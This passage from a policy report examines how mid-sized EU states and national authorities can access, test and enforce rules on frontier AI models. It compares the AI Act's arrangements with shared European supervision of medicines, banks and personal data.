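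A mid-sized state can protect confidential material and answer developers quickly, but it can't easily match three years of contacts or the usefulness of 100 engineers. It would do better to offer developers a test they can't get elsewhere, such as whether a model's safeguards work in Finnish or whether the model can attack a replica of a Portuguese substation.

A small state could also ask for less, such as the ordinary product a week early with all its safeguards on. This is much less risky for a developer than giving a foreign government a version without them. A week would be enough for native speakers to report the worst gaps before the public finds them. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Paris Declaration, which cautiously supports independent evaluation, so a Dutch or Finnish official could reasonably cite it in such a request. OpenAI's quicker handling of ENISA suggests that a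 state should ask several companies at once, since none would want to be the only one to refuse.

### What only the Commission can demand

In April the Commission couldn't have forced Anthropic to hand over Mythos, because its enforcement powers didn't begin until August. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO another reason was that Anthropic hadn't put the model on the market. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model a company uses only internally still counts as on the market if that use is essential to a service it offers in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. A developer that uses an unreleased model to run its European service might therefore fall under the Act, though the Commission would first have to find out about that use.

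Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to require access under Article 92, on the conditions described earlier. Virkkunen had told the Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary", as Pisonero Hernández reports, and a Commission spokesperson said in May that this would apply to Mythos if needed. ENISA got the model about five weeks after the powers took effect. The August deadline may well have influenced Anthropic, but the company had made its offer before then. The Commission described the result as a product of "constructive collaboration" and hasn't said what settled the matter.

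A developer that voluntarily gives access to its next model can negotiate which version the testers see and what they may do with it. A formal demand under Article 92 would give the developer less scope to negotiate, but as long as the Commission prefers to negotiate, nobody will know how quickly a demand would produce access.

The Commission and ENISA are also preparing a blueprint for structured access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, which they are developing with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and plan to have ready by the end of 2026. This platform may be a mid-sized state's most realistic way to reach a restricted model, since developers would have to trust one secure site instead of 27. Governments should ask now whether their agencies will be able to run tests there, or at least submit tests for ENISA to run, because the terms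 of access will be harder to change once the contracts with developers are signed.

### Who may serve as an outside evaluator

A national institute could also gain access to models as an external evaluator. Under the AI Act and its code of practice, outside evaluators help assess models with systemic risk, and the AI Office wants to score them on qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to test for systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office may still change its views as the field develops.

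It has since turned to "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders get roughly the access of an employee for an extended period, including to internal models, documents and staff. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces an online workshop on the subject for January 2027. The questions for it are still very basic:

- whether evaluators should see training data, records of internal use and models that the company never plans to release;
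- who settles a dispute if the evaluators want to widen their investigation;
- how long a company may delay or black out their findings, and whether readers will learn that something is missing.

This overlaps with Hungary's proposal to put EU experts inside the laboratories, but a workshop doesn't give anyone the right to enter them. The Office also hasn't suggested that embedded evaluators could halt a model's development.

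A public institute would meet these criteria fairly well. It doesn't need a developer's money, so it could show financial independence more easily than a private testing firm that depends on contracts with the companies it examines. Expertise would be harder to show. A team of ten couldn't credibly assess every systemic risk, but it might qualify for one subject, such as attacks on power grids. A new institute would also have little published work, and a cybersecurity agency may have done its best work in secret. The Office has asked how confidential work could count towards an evaluator's record.

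An institute could then work for either the developer or the Commission, but should be careful about doing both. A contract with OpenAI could count against the institute if the Commission later needed an evaluator for an OpenAI model. Working for the Commission gives stronger access, but, as with seconded staff, the institute's own ministers probably wouldn't see the findings until the Commission decided to share them.

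A developer might also pick a small institute because it expects an easy examination. The scoring system could reduce this risk if the Office publishes the scores, since a company that repeatedly chose weak evaluators would then have to explain why.

### The American export order

On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse the models, DW reports. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company shut down both models for every user.

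The older Mythos Preview stayed available to some early users, including Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, and Cisco, which makes network equipment (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA was still waiting for the access Anthropic had offered it, so it could not use the model. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries asked the US government to lift the restrictions.

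On 30 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a small group of approved American users. Fable 5 returned for the general public on 1 July, with extra safeguards. Any European government that used Fable had lost access for less than three weeks, but one hoping to test Mythos 5 still had to wait.

The episode shows a limit to every agreement with an American developer and to the Commission's powers. If the Commission demanded access to a model while such an order was in force, the developer could face a European fine for refusing and prosecution at home for complying. Most companies would choose the fine. They would also have a decent defence against it, because the Commission has to show intent or negligence. Threatening to ban the model from the EU market would achieve nothing if the US government had already made it unavailable there.

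States can protect themselves somewhat against losing access. An institute should run its most important tests as soon as it gets access, save the full records, and keep working relationships with more than one developer. It should also build tests that it can run on other models. If an order interrupts its work on Mythos, it could then at least try the same attack with an OpenAI or open-weight model and learn whether the affected systems are vulnerable.

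### What any state can study without permission

The US government can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If open models' lag of four to seven months in hacking also held for April's Mythos Preview, which AISI doesn't assume, equally skilled open models would have appeared between August and November.

While it waited, a team without privileged access could have read the British results in April and built a copy of a hospital network or a grid control system. It could then have removed the safeguards from each new open model and tried the model on that copy, until one broke in. These tests would have shown when the ability reached ordinary criminals, which is the more important date for most hospitals, though they would have come too late to warn hospitals about Mythos itself.

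Open models can't show how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards work, or what their newest models can do. Outsiders partly depend on disclosure for that, and American states now require more of it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law takes effect in Illinois at the same time. In 2028 Illinois will also become the first American state to require yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

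A European official can read the published frameworks the day they appear and check whether a company has weakened a promise since the last version. Incident reports are harder to get because they go to state authorities. A Dutch or Irish institute might ask those authorities for an arrangement to share what they can, which would not require an agreement with the developers or the federal government.

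The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, roughly what Anthropic was earning every ten minutes in June. A false statement could hurt a developer more through lost reputation than through fines, but only if somebody notices it. A small team in Europe can help spot false statements by comparing what a company tells New York with what it publishes for its European customers.

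## What a national authority can enforce against a frontier developer

Under the AI Act, national authorities have no direct power over frontier models, but they can investigate most products that other companies build on those models. Each country must first choose who will do this, and many governments have been slow to decide.

### Who has the job

By August 2025, each EU government had to appoint a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify products. According to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 had appointed both by 17 June 2026, twelve had made partial progress, and six had appointed neither.

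The mid-sized states were about as slow as the rest. Of the 14 with between 5 and 20 million people, Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Ireland had finished making their appointments. Czechia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Sweden had draft laws or announcements, or had made half of the appointments. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Greece had appointed nobody.

The official list of contact points overstates the delay. In April it still had only eight entries, three of them awaiting a final national decision, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Ireland was the only mid-sized state listed, although Denmark, Finland and Hungary had already made their appointments.

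But a formal appointment may not cover every duty. When new transparency duties took effect in August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor and that Danes had nowhere to complain. A 2025 Danish law had given the coordinating role to the Agency for Digital Government, but it may have covered only the duties already in force at the time. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that governments were still discussing their appointments at the Board on 18 November. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a government that misses the deadline.

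Most countries are dividing the work among existing regulators. Ireland has 15 market surveillance authorities, and a Dutch draft law proposes ten. Cullen International (2026) surveyed 19 countries and found that nine, including Belgium, Czechia, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden, had given or planned to give enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. Those regulators are used to dealing with large companies and their lawyers, but few have needed to employ people who can test an AI model.

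Dividing the work also leaves each authority with fewer experts. If each of Ireland's 15 authorities hired two AI specialists, Ireland would need 30, three quarters as many people as work in the EU AI Office's safety unit. A shared technical team would make more sense. It could sit in the national AI office that Ireland planned to open by August 2026 to coordinate the 15 authorities.

Article 70, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 70 AI Act Designation of national competent authorities*, requires governments to give their authorities adequate money, staff and equipment, and to have reported on those resources by August 2025. In a June 2025 letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asked each government whether its authorities' resources were adequate. It didn't ask governments to publish their answers, and a government without an authority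 probably couldn't have given a useful answer. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the supervision of high-risk systems begins. A parliament could ask to see its country's report before that supervision begins.

The few known budgets are modest. In 2023 the Dutch government gave its data protection authority, the AP, €1 million to coordinate oversight of algorithms, and planned to raise this to €3.6 million a year by 2026. That is about the cost of the smallest testing institute described earlier, but the AP must spend it on all kinds of algorithms. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has more than 200 staff and over €25 million a year, most of which goes on ordinary data protection work.

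### Powers over products

Once an authority exists, it can demand documents and data sets from the provider of an AI system, order corrections and impose fines. For a high-risk system, it can also demand the source code if testing and documents aren't enough to determine whether the system complies.

EU product law lets inspectors buy a product under a false name and take it apart, and Article 74 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets them do this remotely. For AI, this could mean opening an ordinary customer account, so that the provider can't give inspectors a more careful version than other customers get.

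Article 79 covers systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates the system and, if it breaks the Act's rules, orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the provider does nothing, the authority can ban the system from the national market and notify the Commission and the other member states. These have three months to object. If none does, the ban counts as justified and the other member states have to take corresponding measures. The Commission settles any dispute.

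Article 79 of the EU AI Act gives a small country unusual influence. A well-argued Finnish decision against a Finnish or American product could remove it from the market in all 27 member states, without the other 26 having to repeat the investigation. Larger countries would need a reason to object to the decision, whereas anyone could ignore a report from an AI institute.

The Digital Omnibus has taken the developers' own products, such as ChatGPT, out of this procedure and put them under the AI Office. ChatGPT now also falls under the Office because the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine under the EU's platform law, as Uuk reported in October. A national authority that finds a fault in ChatGPT can only send the Office a request. If the Office opens a case, it must tell the national authority about major steps such as a fine or a recall, according to the official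 text on EUR-Lex.

The AI Office's procedure for such cases is also unfinished. In November the Commission was still consulting on rules about time limits and access to case files. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the draft but asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. A national authority may have received its best evidence from such third parties, so it has a direct interest in whether they are protected.

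If a national authority investigating a high-risk system can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, Article 75 gives the AI Office 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant, but the authority can't examine the model itself.

### A Dutch hiring tool on an American model

Suppose a firm in Utrecht sells a program, built on an American developer's model, that ranks job applicants. In 2028 a rejected engineer complains that the program prefers men. The draft law would make several Dutch authorities responsible for different sectors, so assume the complaint reaches the data protection authority (AP).

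The AP's inspectors open a customer account and submit 2,000 pairs of applications, identical except that one has a woman's name and the other a man's. The program ranks the man higher in 1,300 pairs, far more than chance would explain. The AP then demands the firm's documents. They show that the firm tested its program for speed and spelling but never for discrimination. They also show that the firm did no training of its own, so the preference for men probably comes from the model.

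The Omnibus requires the firm and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply with the Act, so the firm should be able to say more about the model. But a Dutch firm with 40 employees has little bargaining power against an American company with billions in revenue, and may have accepted sparse documentation. The AP therefore asks the AI Office for the developer's test results on discrimination. Within 30 days it learns that the developer tested for bias in general conversation but never in hiring.

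By now the AP has enough evidence to act against the firm. It orders a correction within 15 working days and could also impose a fine. The maximum fine for small companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so if the firm's turnover is €10 million, it would pay at most €300,000. The firm removes names from the applications before they reach the model, checks that the gap has gone, and stays in business. The engineer's complaint has led to a better product within a few months.

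The American developer has changed nothing. Its model still ranks applicants in products from Swedish, Portuguese and German providers, and each provider may have to discover the model's preference for men for itself. The AP can't order the developer to retrain the model or warn its other customers. It can ask the Commission to act, but the developer may not have broken any rule. The Act's extra duties for advanced models cover only systemic risks, and a preference for men in job applications may not count as one.

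The only influence the Netherlands still has over the developer is indirect. If the AP publishes the result, other firms that build hiring tools can ask the developer about it or switch to a competitor. The AP can also send its test to the other national authorities and pass any matching results to the AI Office.

The result would be different if someone other than the Utrecht firm had built the tool.

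| Who makes the hiring tool | What the Dutch authority can do itself | What it has to ask the AI Office for |
|---|---|---|
| A Dutch firm, on an American model | Investigate, correct, fine or ban the tool; supervise employers that use it | Information about the model; action against its developer |
| The American developer | Supervise only the Dutch employers that use the tool | Action against the tool or the model |
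| A Dutch employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool | Treat the employer as the tool's provider, with all of a provider's duties | Information about the model; action against its developer |

In the last of these cases, the employer could be left with duties it can't meet. A chatbot's provider normally has to help anyone who turns its system into a high-risk one, but not if it has clearly prohibited customers from doing so. A sentence in the terms of use may therefore be enough for the provider to avoid handing over its documentation.

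If the complaint came before the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, the AP would have to rely on other rules, such as data protection law, equal treatment law or the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work. Providers can also delay the new duties by selling early. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, if a provider lawfully sells one unit of a type of system before the deadline, the grace period also covers later units of the same type. The Utrecht firm could therefore keep selling its 2027 version without meeting the new duties until it significantly changed the design. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change, and the firm would probably want to do that within a year because models are improving so quickly.

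### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Data protection law applies more directly to frontier developers. It covers any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, whether the company calls its product a model or a system. Developers handle such data when they train models on internet text and when they store users' conversations.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data in training, didn't inform people properly and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users almost immediately. It reopened the service on 28 April, after meeting a list of conditions:

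- It published a clearer explanation of how it used personal data for training.
- It gave Europeans a form for objecting to that use.
- It asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

OpenAI didn't retrain the model, so Italians returned to the same chatbot with better notices. Still, a single authority changed the conduct of the world's best-known AI developer in four weeks, and Europeans outside Italy could use the form too. OpenAI can't have responded only to protect its Italian sales. It later said its revenue in Italy over the relevant period was about a twentieth of the fine that followed, which would be less than €1 million. It probably worried more that other countries would copy the order. Two weeks after the order, Europe's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

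The fine took much longer than the emergency order and achieved less. In December 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then, the changes OpenAI made in 2023 had been in place for almost three years. An authority that wants quick results may therefore do better with a narrow emergency order than with a large penalty. It still needs a case that a judge will uphold, because a company that expects to win in court has less reason to comply with the next order.

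The Garante's order against DeepSeek had a weaker effect. In January 2025 it asked the Chinese developer what data it collected and where it stored that data. The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but its main models were open-weight, and an order about personal data couldn't stop people from running their own copies.

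Italy's competition authority got further with consumer law. It opened a case against DeepSeek in June 2025 because the service didn't warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false or invented. The authority closed the case around the turn of the year, after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, including in Italian. The change was small, but DeepSeek had previously denied being subject to European law.

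### Ireland and the training of Grok

Ireland offers the best evidence on what a mid-sized state can do, because many American developers serve Europeans through Irish companies. OpenAI has done so since February 2024, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission the lead authority for the company's European data processing, so Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could not simply repeat its 2023 order against OpenAI today.

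In August 2024 the Irish commission went to the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, its AI chatbot. It was the first time the commission had used this emergency power. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made the commitment permanent in September, so the court never had to rule on whether the training was lawful.

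Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into X's use of public posts to train Grok. It opened a second in February 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. X had already restricted the tool in January under pressure from several governments and the European Commission, so little of that change can be attributed to Ireland. Most of the training covered by the first inquiry had also already taken place. An inquiry can end in a fine or an order to delete data, but it rarely stops a developer before it concludes.

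Informal pressure from the Irish commission has delayed other companies for longer. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 because the commission had not received enough information about privacy, and launched it a month later with some changes. In June 2024, at the commission's request, Meta paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts. It began the training in May 2025, with clearer notices and a simpler way to object. Ireland, a country of five and a half million people, had imposed an eleven-month delay, a long time in AI, without a fine. Meta publicly complained about it.

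These powers have a narrow purpose, however. The Irish commission could delay Meta because its AI training used Europeans' personal data. It could not have delayed a model for being good at designing pathogens or hacking into hospital systems, and a court would probably overturn an order that used privacy as a pretext. Data protection authorities can influence how developers collect data, inform users and protect children, but most of the dangers that worry AI security institutes lie outside their remit.

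### Pressure on the enforcers

The US government has made it riskier to enforce rules against American companies. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules that burden American companies. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States over what it called censorship of American platforms. One of them was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped write the EU's platform law. The head of a small national authority may reasonably wonder whether issuing an order against OpenAI would get them barred too.

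The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections, and Uuk reports that the EU hopes this will make an international agreement on AI easier. The victory may help a national enforcer less in the short run, because the president can still restrict visas and has considerable power over tariffs.

Regulators also face pressure from their country's economic dependence on the companies they supervise. In 2024, ten corporate groups, most of them American, paid more than half of Ireland's corporation tax. Staff at the Data Protection Commission know this without being told by a minister. Critics have long accused the commission of being too gentle with the companies it supervises, but its actions on Grok, Bard and Meta's training plans show that it does sometimes confront them. The law protects its independence, and its commissioners can't easily lose their jobs over an unpopular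 decision.

Not all of the new AI authorities are independent of government. The Act requires them to be independent and impartial, yet Hungary made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority. Ireland's first contact point was its minister for enterprise, tourism and employment, whose department also works to attract foreign companies. A minister who has just welcomed a company's new data centre would find it hard to investigate that company impartially. Moving the job to a regulator with a fixed term and its own budget would cost little.

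Ireland's role as host country gives it less power under the AI Act than under data protection law. An earlier version of the Omnibus would have given it a reserve power over AI in very large platforms and search engines. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the authority in the country of a provider's main establishment could have acted if the Commission hadn't opened proceedings for the same infringement. The final law instead gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility. This relieves Irish officials of some pressure, but they cannot step in if the Commission hesitates.

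### Whether one active authority is better than none

Even counting the national authorities is difficult. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries, while the law firm CMS puts the number in the EU at about 2,000 in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. The higher figure presumably includes local and specialised bodies that already check the safety of products such as toys and machines. CMS warns that so many authorities may apply the same law differently. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) likewise argues that enforcement now tests the single market more than national rules do.

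In its strongest form, this worry implies that fragmented enforcement is worse than none. A company could satisfy the Swedish authority and still have the same product banned in Portugal. It would pay for lawyers in both countries, and if the two authorities had merely read an unclear rule differently, the public would be no safer. Large developers can afford this much more easily than the firm in Utrecht. Since national authorities mainly supervise companies that build on other companies' models, inconsistent enforcement would mostly hurt European firms and leave the American developers unaffected.

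Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT shows that a national authority can get results without first coordinating with others. No other European authority had stopped ChatGPT, and OpenAI would have had much less reason to hurry if the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had waited for all of them to agree. The order led to a joint task force and to changes by OpenAI that people elsewhere in Europe could also use.

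The order worked because the Garante had power over the developer itself, could interrupt the service at once, and asked for things that OpenAI could provide in a month. Ireland had the same advantages with X. A similar order against DeepSeek achieved less because the company had little business in Italy to lose. A national authority under the AI Act usually lacks power over the developer, because its orders go to the firm that built the product. It could still influence developers by publishing its findings and getting authorities elsewhere to repeat its tests.

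The risk of national authorities making contradictory decisions seems manageable by comparison. Article 79 gives other countries three months to object to a national ban, and if one does, the Commission decides. Two authorities could also agree on a test before either acts, so that a company wouldn't have to prove the same thing twice. Ten of the 14 mid-sized states still hadn't finished setting up their authorities in June, so the rejected engineer is more likely to have no authority to complain to than to find two that disagree.

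## Whether shared European supervision has worked in other fields

EU countries already share supervision of medicines, banks and personal data. In each field, national authorities do much of the work, and a European body can make or force a common decision. For a mid-sized state, medicines are the most encouraging precedent and data protection is the least encouraging.

### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU can apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA has about 1,000 staff, but national agencies do most of the scientific assessment. One agency serves as rapporteur and another as co-rapporteur, and their experts study the company's data and write the assessment reports. According to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), the choice of these two agencies depends on who has the best expertise for the product, and they can add experts from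 other countries to their teams.

The other countries check the lead country's work. When the Netherlands isn't leading an assessment, its Medicines Evaluation Board still evaluates the medicine and the rapporteur's report before the joint committee meets, as *Assessing the credibility of a drug's effects* describes. Every member state has a seat on that committee, which recommends approval or refusal. The European Commission then makes one decision for the whole EU.

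Companies pay for most of this through fees. In 2025 EMA took in about €590 million and passed about €235 million of its fee income to national agencies for their assessments and safety monitoring. That is an average of nearly €8 million for each of the 30 countries in the system (the EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The amounts vary widely because agencies are paid only for the work they do. A small country with a good agency can therefore employ more experts than its own budget would allow.

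Mid-sized states do much of the work in the EMA system. The Dutch and Swedish agencies have long been among the most frequent rapporteurs. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) list a Portuguese chair of the management board, and vice-chairs from Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden on four scientific committees. Critics of central assessment had feared a decline at national level, according to *Towards a Unified European View of Clinical Evidence*, but the national agencies became the system's main source of expertise.

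The network also kept working after it lost a major member. Before Britain left the EU, EMA moved responsibility for more than 370 medicines from the British agency to agencies in other countries. EMA had long warning of the departure and could turn to dozens of other agencies with trained assessors. Five countries that relied on a single Swedish biology team would have neither long warning nor other trained assessors if they lost that team.

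In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended 104 medicines and rejected seven, and companies withdrew another 20 applications, mostly because their data were too weak (EMA's *Key figures in 2025*). About one application in five therefore failed. It took an average of 421 days to get from the start of an assessment to the Commission's decision, including the time companies took to answer questions. Even the accelerated procedure took 209 days. If EMA had begun an accelerated assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would have finished in November, after Anthropic had released two newer versions.

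Some of EMA's methods would transfer to AI more easily than its timetable. EMA normally uses two lead agencies, but in March 2025 it began a two-year trial of using only one for simpler applications to sell biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological medicines. EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* says the aim is to make the best use of the available experts. AI evaluators could likewise assign two teams to a test of biological risk and one to a check of safeguards in Finnish.

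Medicines also offer a precedent for inspecting companies abroad. In 2025 European authorities issued 160 certificates of good manufacturing practice for sites in the United States and 135 for sites in India after inspections. They also found 17 sites worldwide that didn't comply. Medicines made at such a site cannot be sold in the EU, according to EMA's *2024 annual report*. European inspectors have no official authority in the United States, but manufacturers that want European customers have a good reason to let them in. Hungary's plan to put EU experts inside AI laboratories could work in the same way. The American government might object more strongly to AI inspections, though, because it inspects European drug factories in return and Europe has no frontier laboratory for it to inspect.

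### Banks

Since 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, currently just over a hundred. Each bank has a joint supervisory team, led by an ECB official, with members from the ECB and from national supervisors in the countries where the bank operates. The team examines the bank's risks and prepares decisions, such as how much extra capital the bank must hold. The ECB makes those decisions and charges the banks for the cost of its supervision.

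Joint teams suit frontier AI better than EMA's procedure in one respect, because they follow a company for years instead of approving one product. A joint team for Anthropic wouldn't have to start again with each version of Mythos. The national members also keep working for their own supervisors, unlike experts seconded to the AI Office, so those supervisors learn what the team finds.

If the AI Office set up teams of eight for five developers, it would need 40 people, as many as its whole safety unit. If national authorities supplied half of each team, it would need 20. The record in banking suggests that they wouldn't send everyone needed. Inquirer Business' *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* reports that in 2023 the European Court of Auditors found that nine of 22 national supervisors had supplied too few people for the joint teams. The ECB had also decided not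 to increase its own staff from 2023. Voluntary promises of staff for AI would probably be even less reliable, because joint supervision of banks has a firm legal basis and followed a financial crisis that cost governments enormous sums.

The auditors also found that the ECB applied its rules inconsistently, took too long over capital decisions and was too lenient with the riskiest banks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). Mediaconnect's *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement* reports that, for the highest-risk banks, the ECB consistently chose the bottom of the ranges it had set for extra capital requirements. The ECB also often failed to take tougher measures when a bank's risks stayed high and its controls stayed weak.

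In its reply to the auditors, the ECB (2023) defended its approach as the most efficient and effective, and pointed to a fall in non-performing loans (those that borrowers have stopped repaying properly). This evidence is relevant, but a growing economy also reduces bad loans, and a fall across all banks doesn't show much about how the ECB treated the worst ones. Pooling gave the supervisors more information and a stronger legal position, but it didn't make them willing to impose the harshest measures. Critics also doubt that the Commission would be willing to impose such measures on American AI developers.

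An earlier audit found that the ECB had no complete system for evaluating the national staff in its teams and no proper database of their skills, according to EU Reporter. The ECB also withheld many documents from the auditors. Neven Mates, who was responsible for the audit, said they had been able to do their job "only partially". An AI network could avoid these faults from the start. The AI Office will hold secrets at least as sensitive as the ECB's, so legislators should decide in advance which auditors may see them.

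### Data protection

Under the GDPR, a company that operates in several countries deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main European establishment. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and can't reach an agreement with the lead authority, the European Data Protection Board, in which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

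Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads many of the cases against American technology companies, and other authorities have repeatedly thought it too mild. It proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but raised the fine to €225 million after the European Data Protection Board intervened. That decision came in 2021, nearly three years after the investigation began. In 2023 the Irish commission did not want to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but the Board required a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

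The European Data Protection Board changed the results of important cases, but only after long investigations that other countries had little chance to influence. The Irish Data Protection Commission completed 79% of the cross-border complaints it led between May 2018 and September 2023, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU agrees on GDPR cross-border enforcement reform*. That is better than the commission's reputation suggests, but a quick settlement over one person's account counts the same in this figure as a case about how a company treats millions of users. Translation, differences in national procedure and a shortage of staff slowed the system.

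The European Parliament and Council's *Laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) is meant to speed up cross-border enforcement of the GDPR. The lead authority normally has three months to send the other authorities a summary of the main issues and 15 months to produce a draft decision, which it can extend by up to 12 months in complex cases. Authorities must share relevant information within a week of getting it. If they disagree about the scope of a complaint-based investigation, the European Data Protection Board decides it early on.

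The new rules on cross-border GDPR enforcement cover only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, so the first 15-month deadline won't expire until the summer of 2028. Even with these deadlines, enforcement would be very slow for AI. If the longest deadline had applied to a case opened in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, there could be no draft decision until December 2026.

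A late decision also remains valid, which weakens the deadlines. But if the lead authority extends its deadline and then misses it, another authority that has warned of an urgent need to act can take temporary measures in its own country. The AI Act has no such safeguard for models, and a narrow reserve power like this would answer one of the main objections to leaving oversight of frontier models to Brussels.

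### What made the difference

| | Medicines | Banks | Personal data | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies; national agencies get a share | Banks | Mostly national taxpayers | Mostly EU taxpayers |
| Who leads | National agencies with the right expertise | The ECB, with national staff | Authority where the company is based | The AI Office |
| Who sees the files | All member states | ECB and national members of the team | Other authorities, often late | The AI Office; national authorities on request |
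| Who decides | The Commission | The ECB | Lead authority, or the Board in a dispute | The Commission |
| What the company does meanwhile | Waits | Keeps operating | Keeps operating | Keeps selling |

Three fields are too few to prove which of these conditions matters most. Fees and binding decisions aren't enough, since banking has both and auditors still found the supervision lenient. Medicines and data protection differ most sharply. In medicines, the network gives the work to agencies that are good at it and pays them. In data protection, companies in effect choose their lead authority when they choose a headquarters, so other countries can't earn a larger role by hiring better investigators, and Irish taxpayers pay for investigations on behalf of the whole EU.

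Who loses from delay may matter just as much. A drug company loses sales every day until it gets a decision, so it has a strong reason to answer questions quickly and fully. A company under a data protection investigation keeps operating and may profit from each month of delay. Frontier developers are in a similar position to the company under investigation, because they can release a model while the AI Office is still reading their answers. Mandatory testing before release, which the Nordic appeal called for, would shift some of the cost of delay onto developers, provided the test took weeks rather than 209 days.

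Frontier AI already has a single decision-maker, which data protection lacks, and no member state except France has a major developer to protect. This should prevent a repeat of the Irish problem. But having no frontier developer also makes expertise harder to build. Denmark and Belgium have large drug industries, and scientists from those industries sometimes go to work for the regulator. A Danish AI institute would have to look for people with frontier experience in London or San Francisco.

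The small number of developers makes supervision cheaper but leaves less work for countries to share. EMA received 105 applications for human medicines in 2025. With two lead agencies for each, countries would average seven assignments. If the AI Office examined 15 frontier models a year, each with two lead institutes, they would average one. Few governments would keep a team of ten for one assignment a year. It would be better to divide the examination of each model by subject, as in the hypothetical five-country agreement. With five subjects and two lead institutes for each, there would be 150 assignments for the same 15 models, and each team would improve with practice.

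Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than for the older fields. National medicines experts see competing companies' unpublished data, and bank supervisors see figures that could start a run on a bank, so officials from many countries can evidently keep commercial secrets. But anyone could use a leaked method for getting around a model's biological safeguards. A duty to share every file within a week would be reckless for such material. A better rule would require the lead institute to share its conclusion, how it reached it and how confident it is within a week, and let only a few cleared experts see the rest, as with the Swedish risk ratings.

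### A supervisory fee for developers

The AI Act has no general supervisory fee for model developers, but the EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), offers a precedent. The Commission estimates the coming year's cost of supervising very large platforms and search engines and divides it among them. It starts with a basic amount for each service and adjusts it for the number of users, according to the fee rules on Eurlexa.

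The European Commission collected €54.8 million in fees for 2026, and every company paid on time, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). In 2025 the fee paid for outside experts, software and the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff, more than three times as many as in the AI Office's safety unit.

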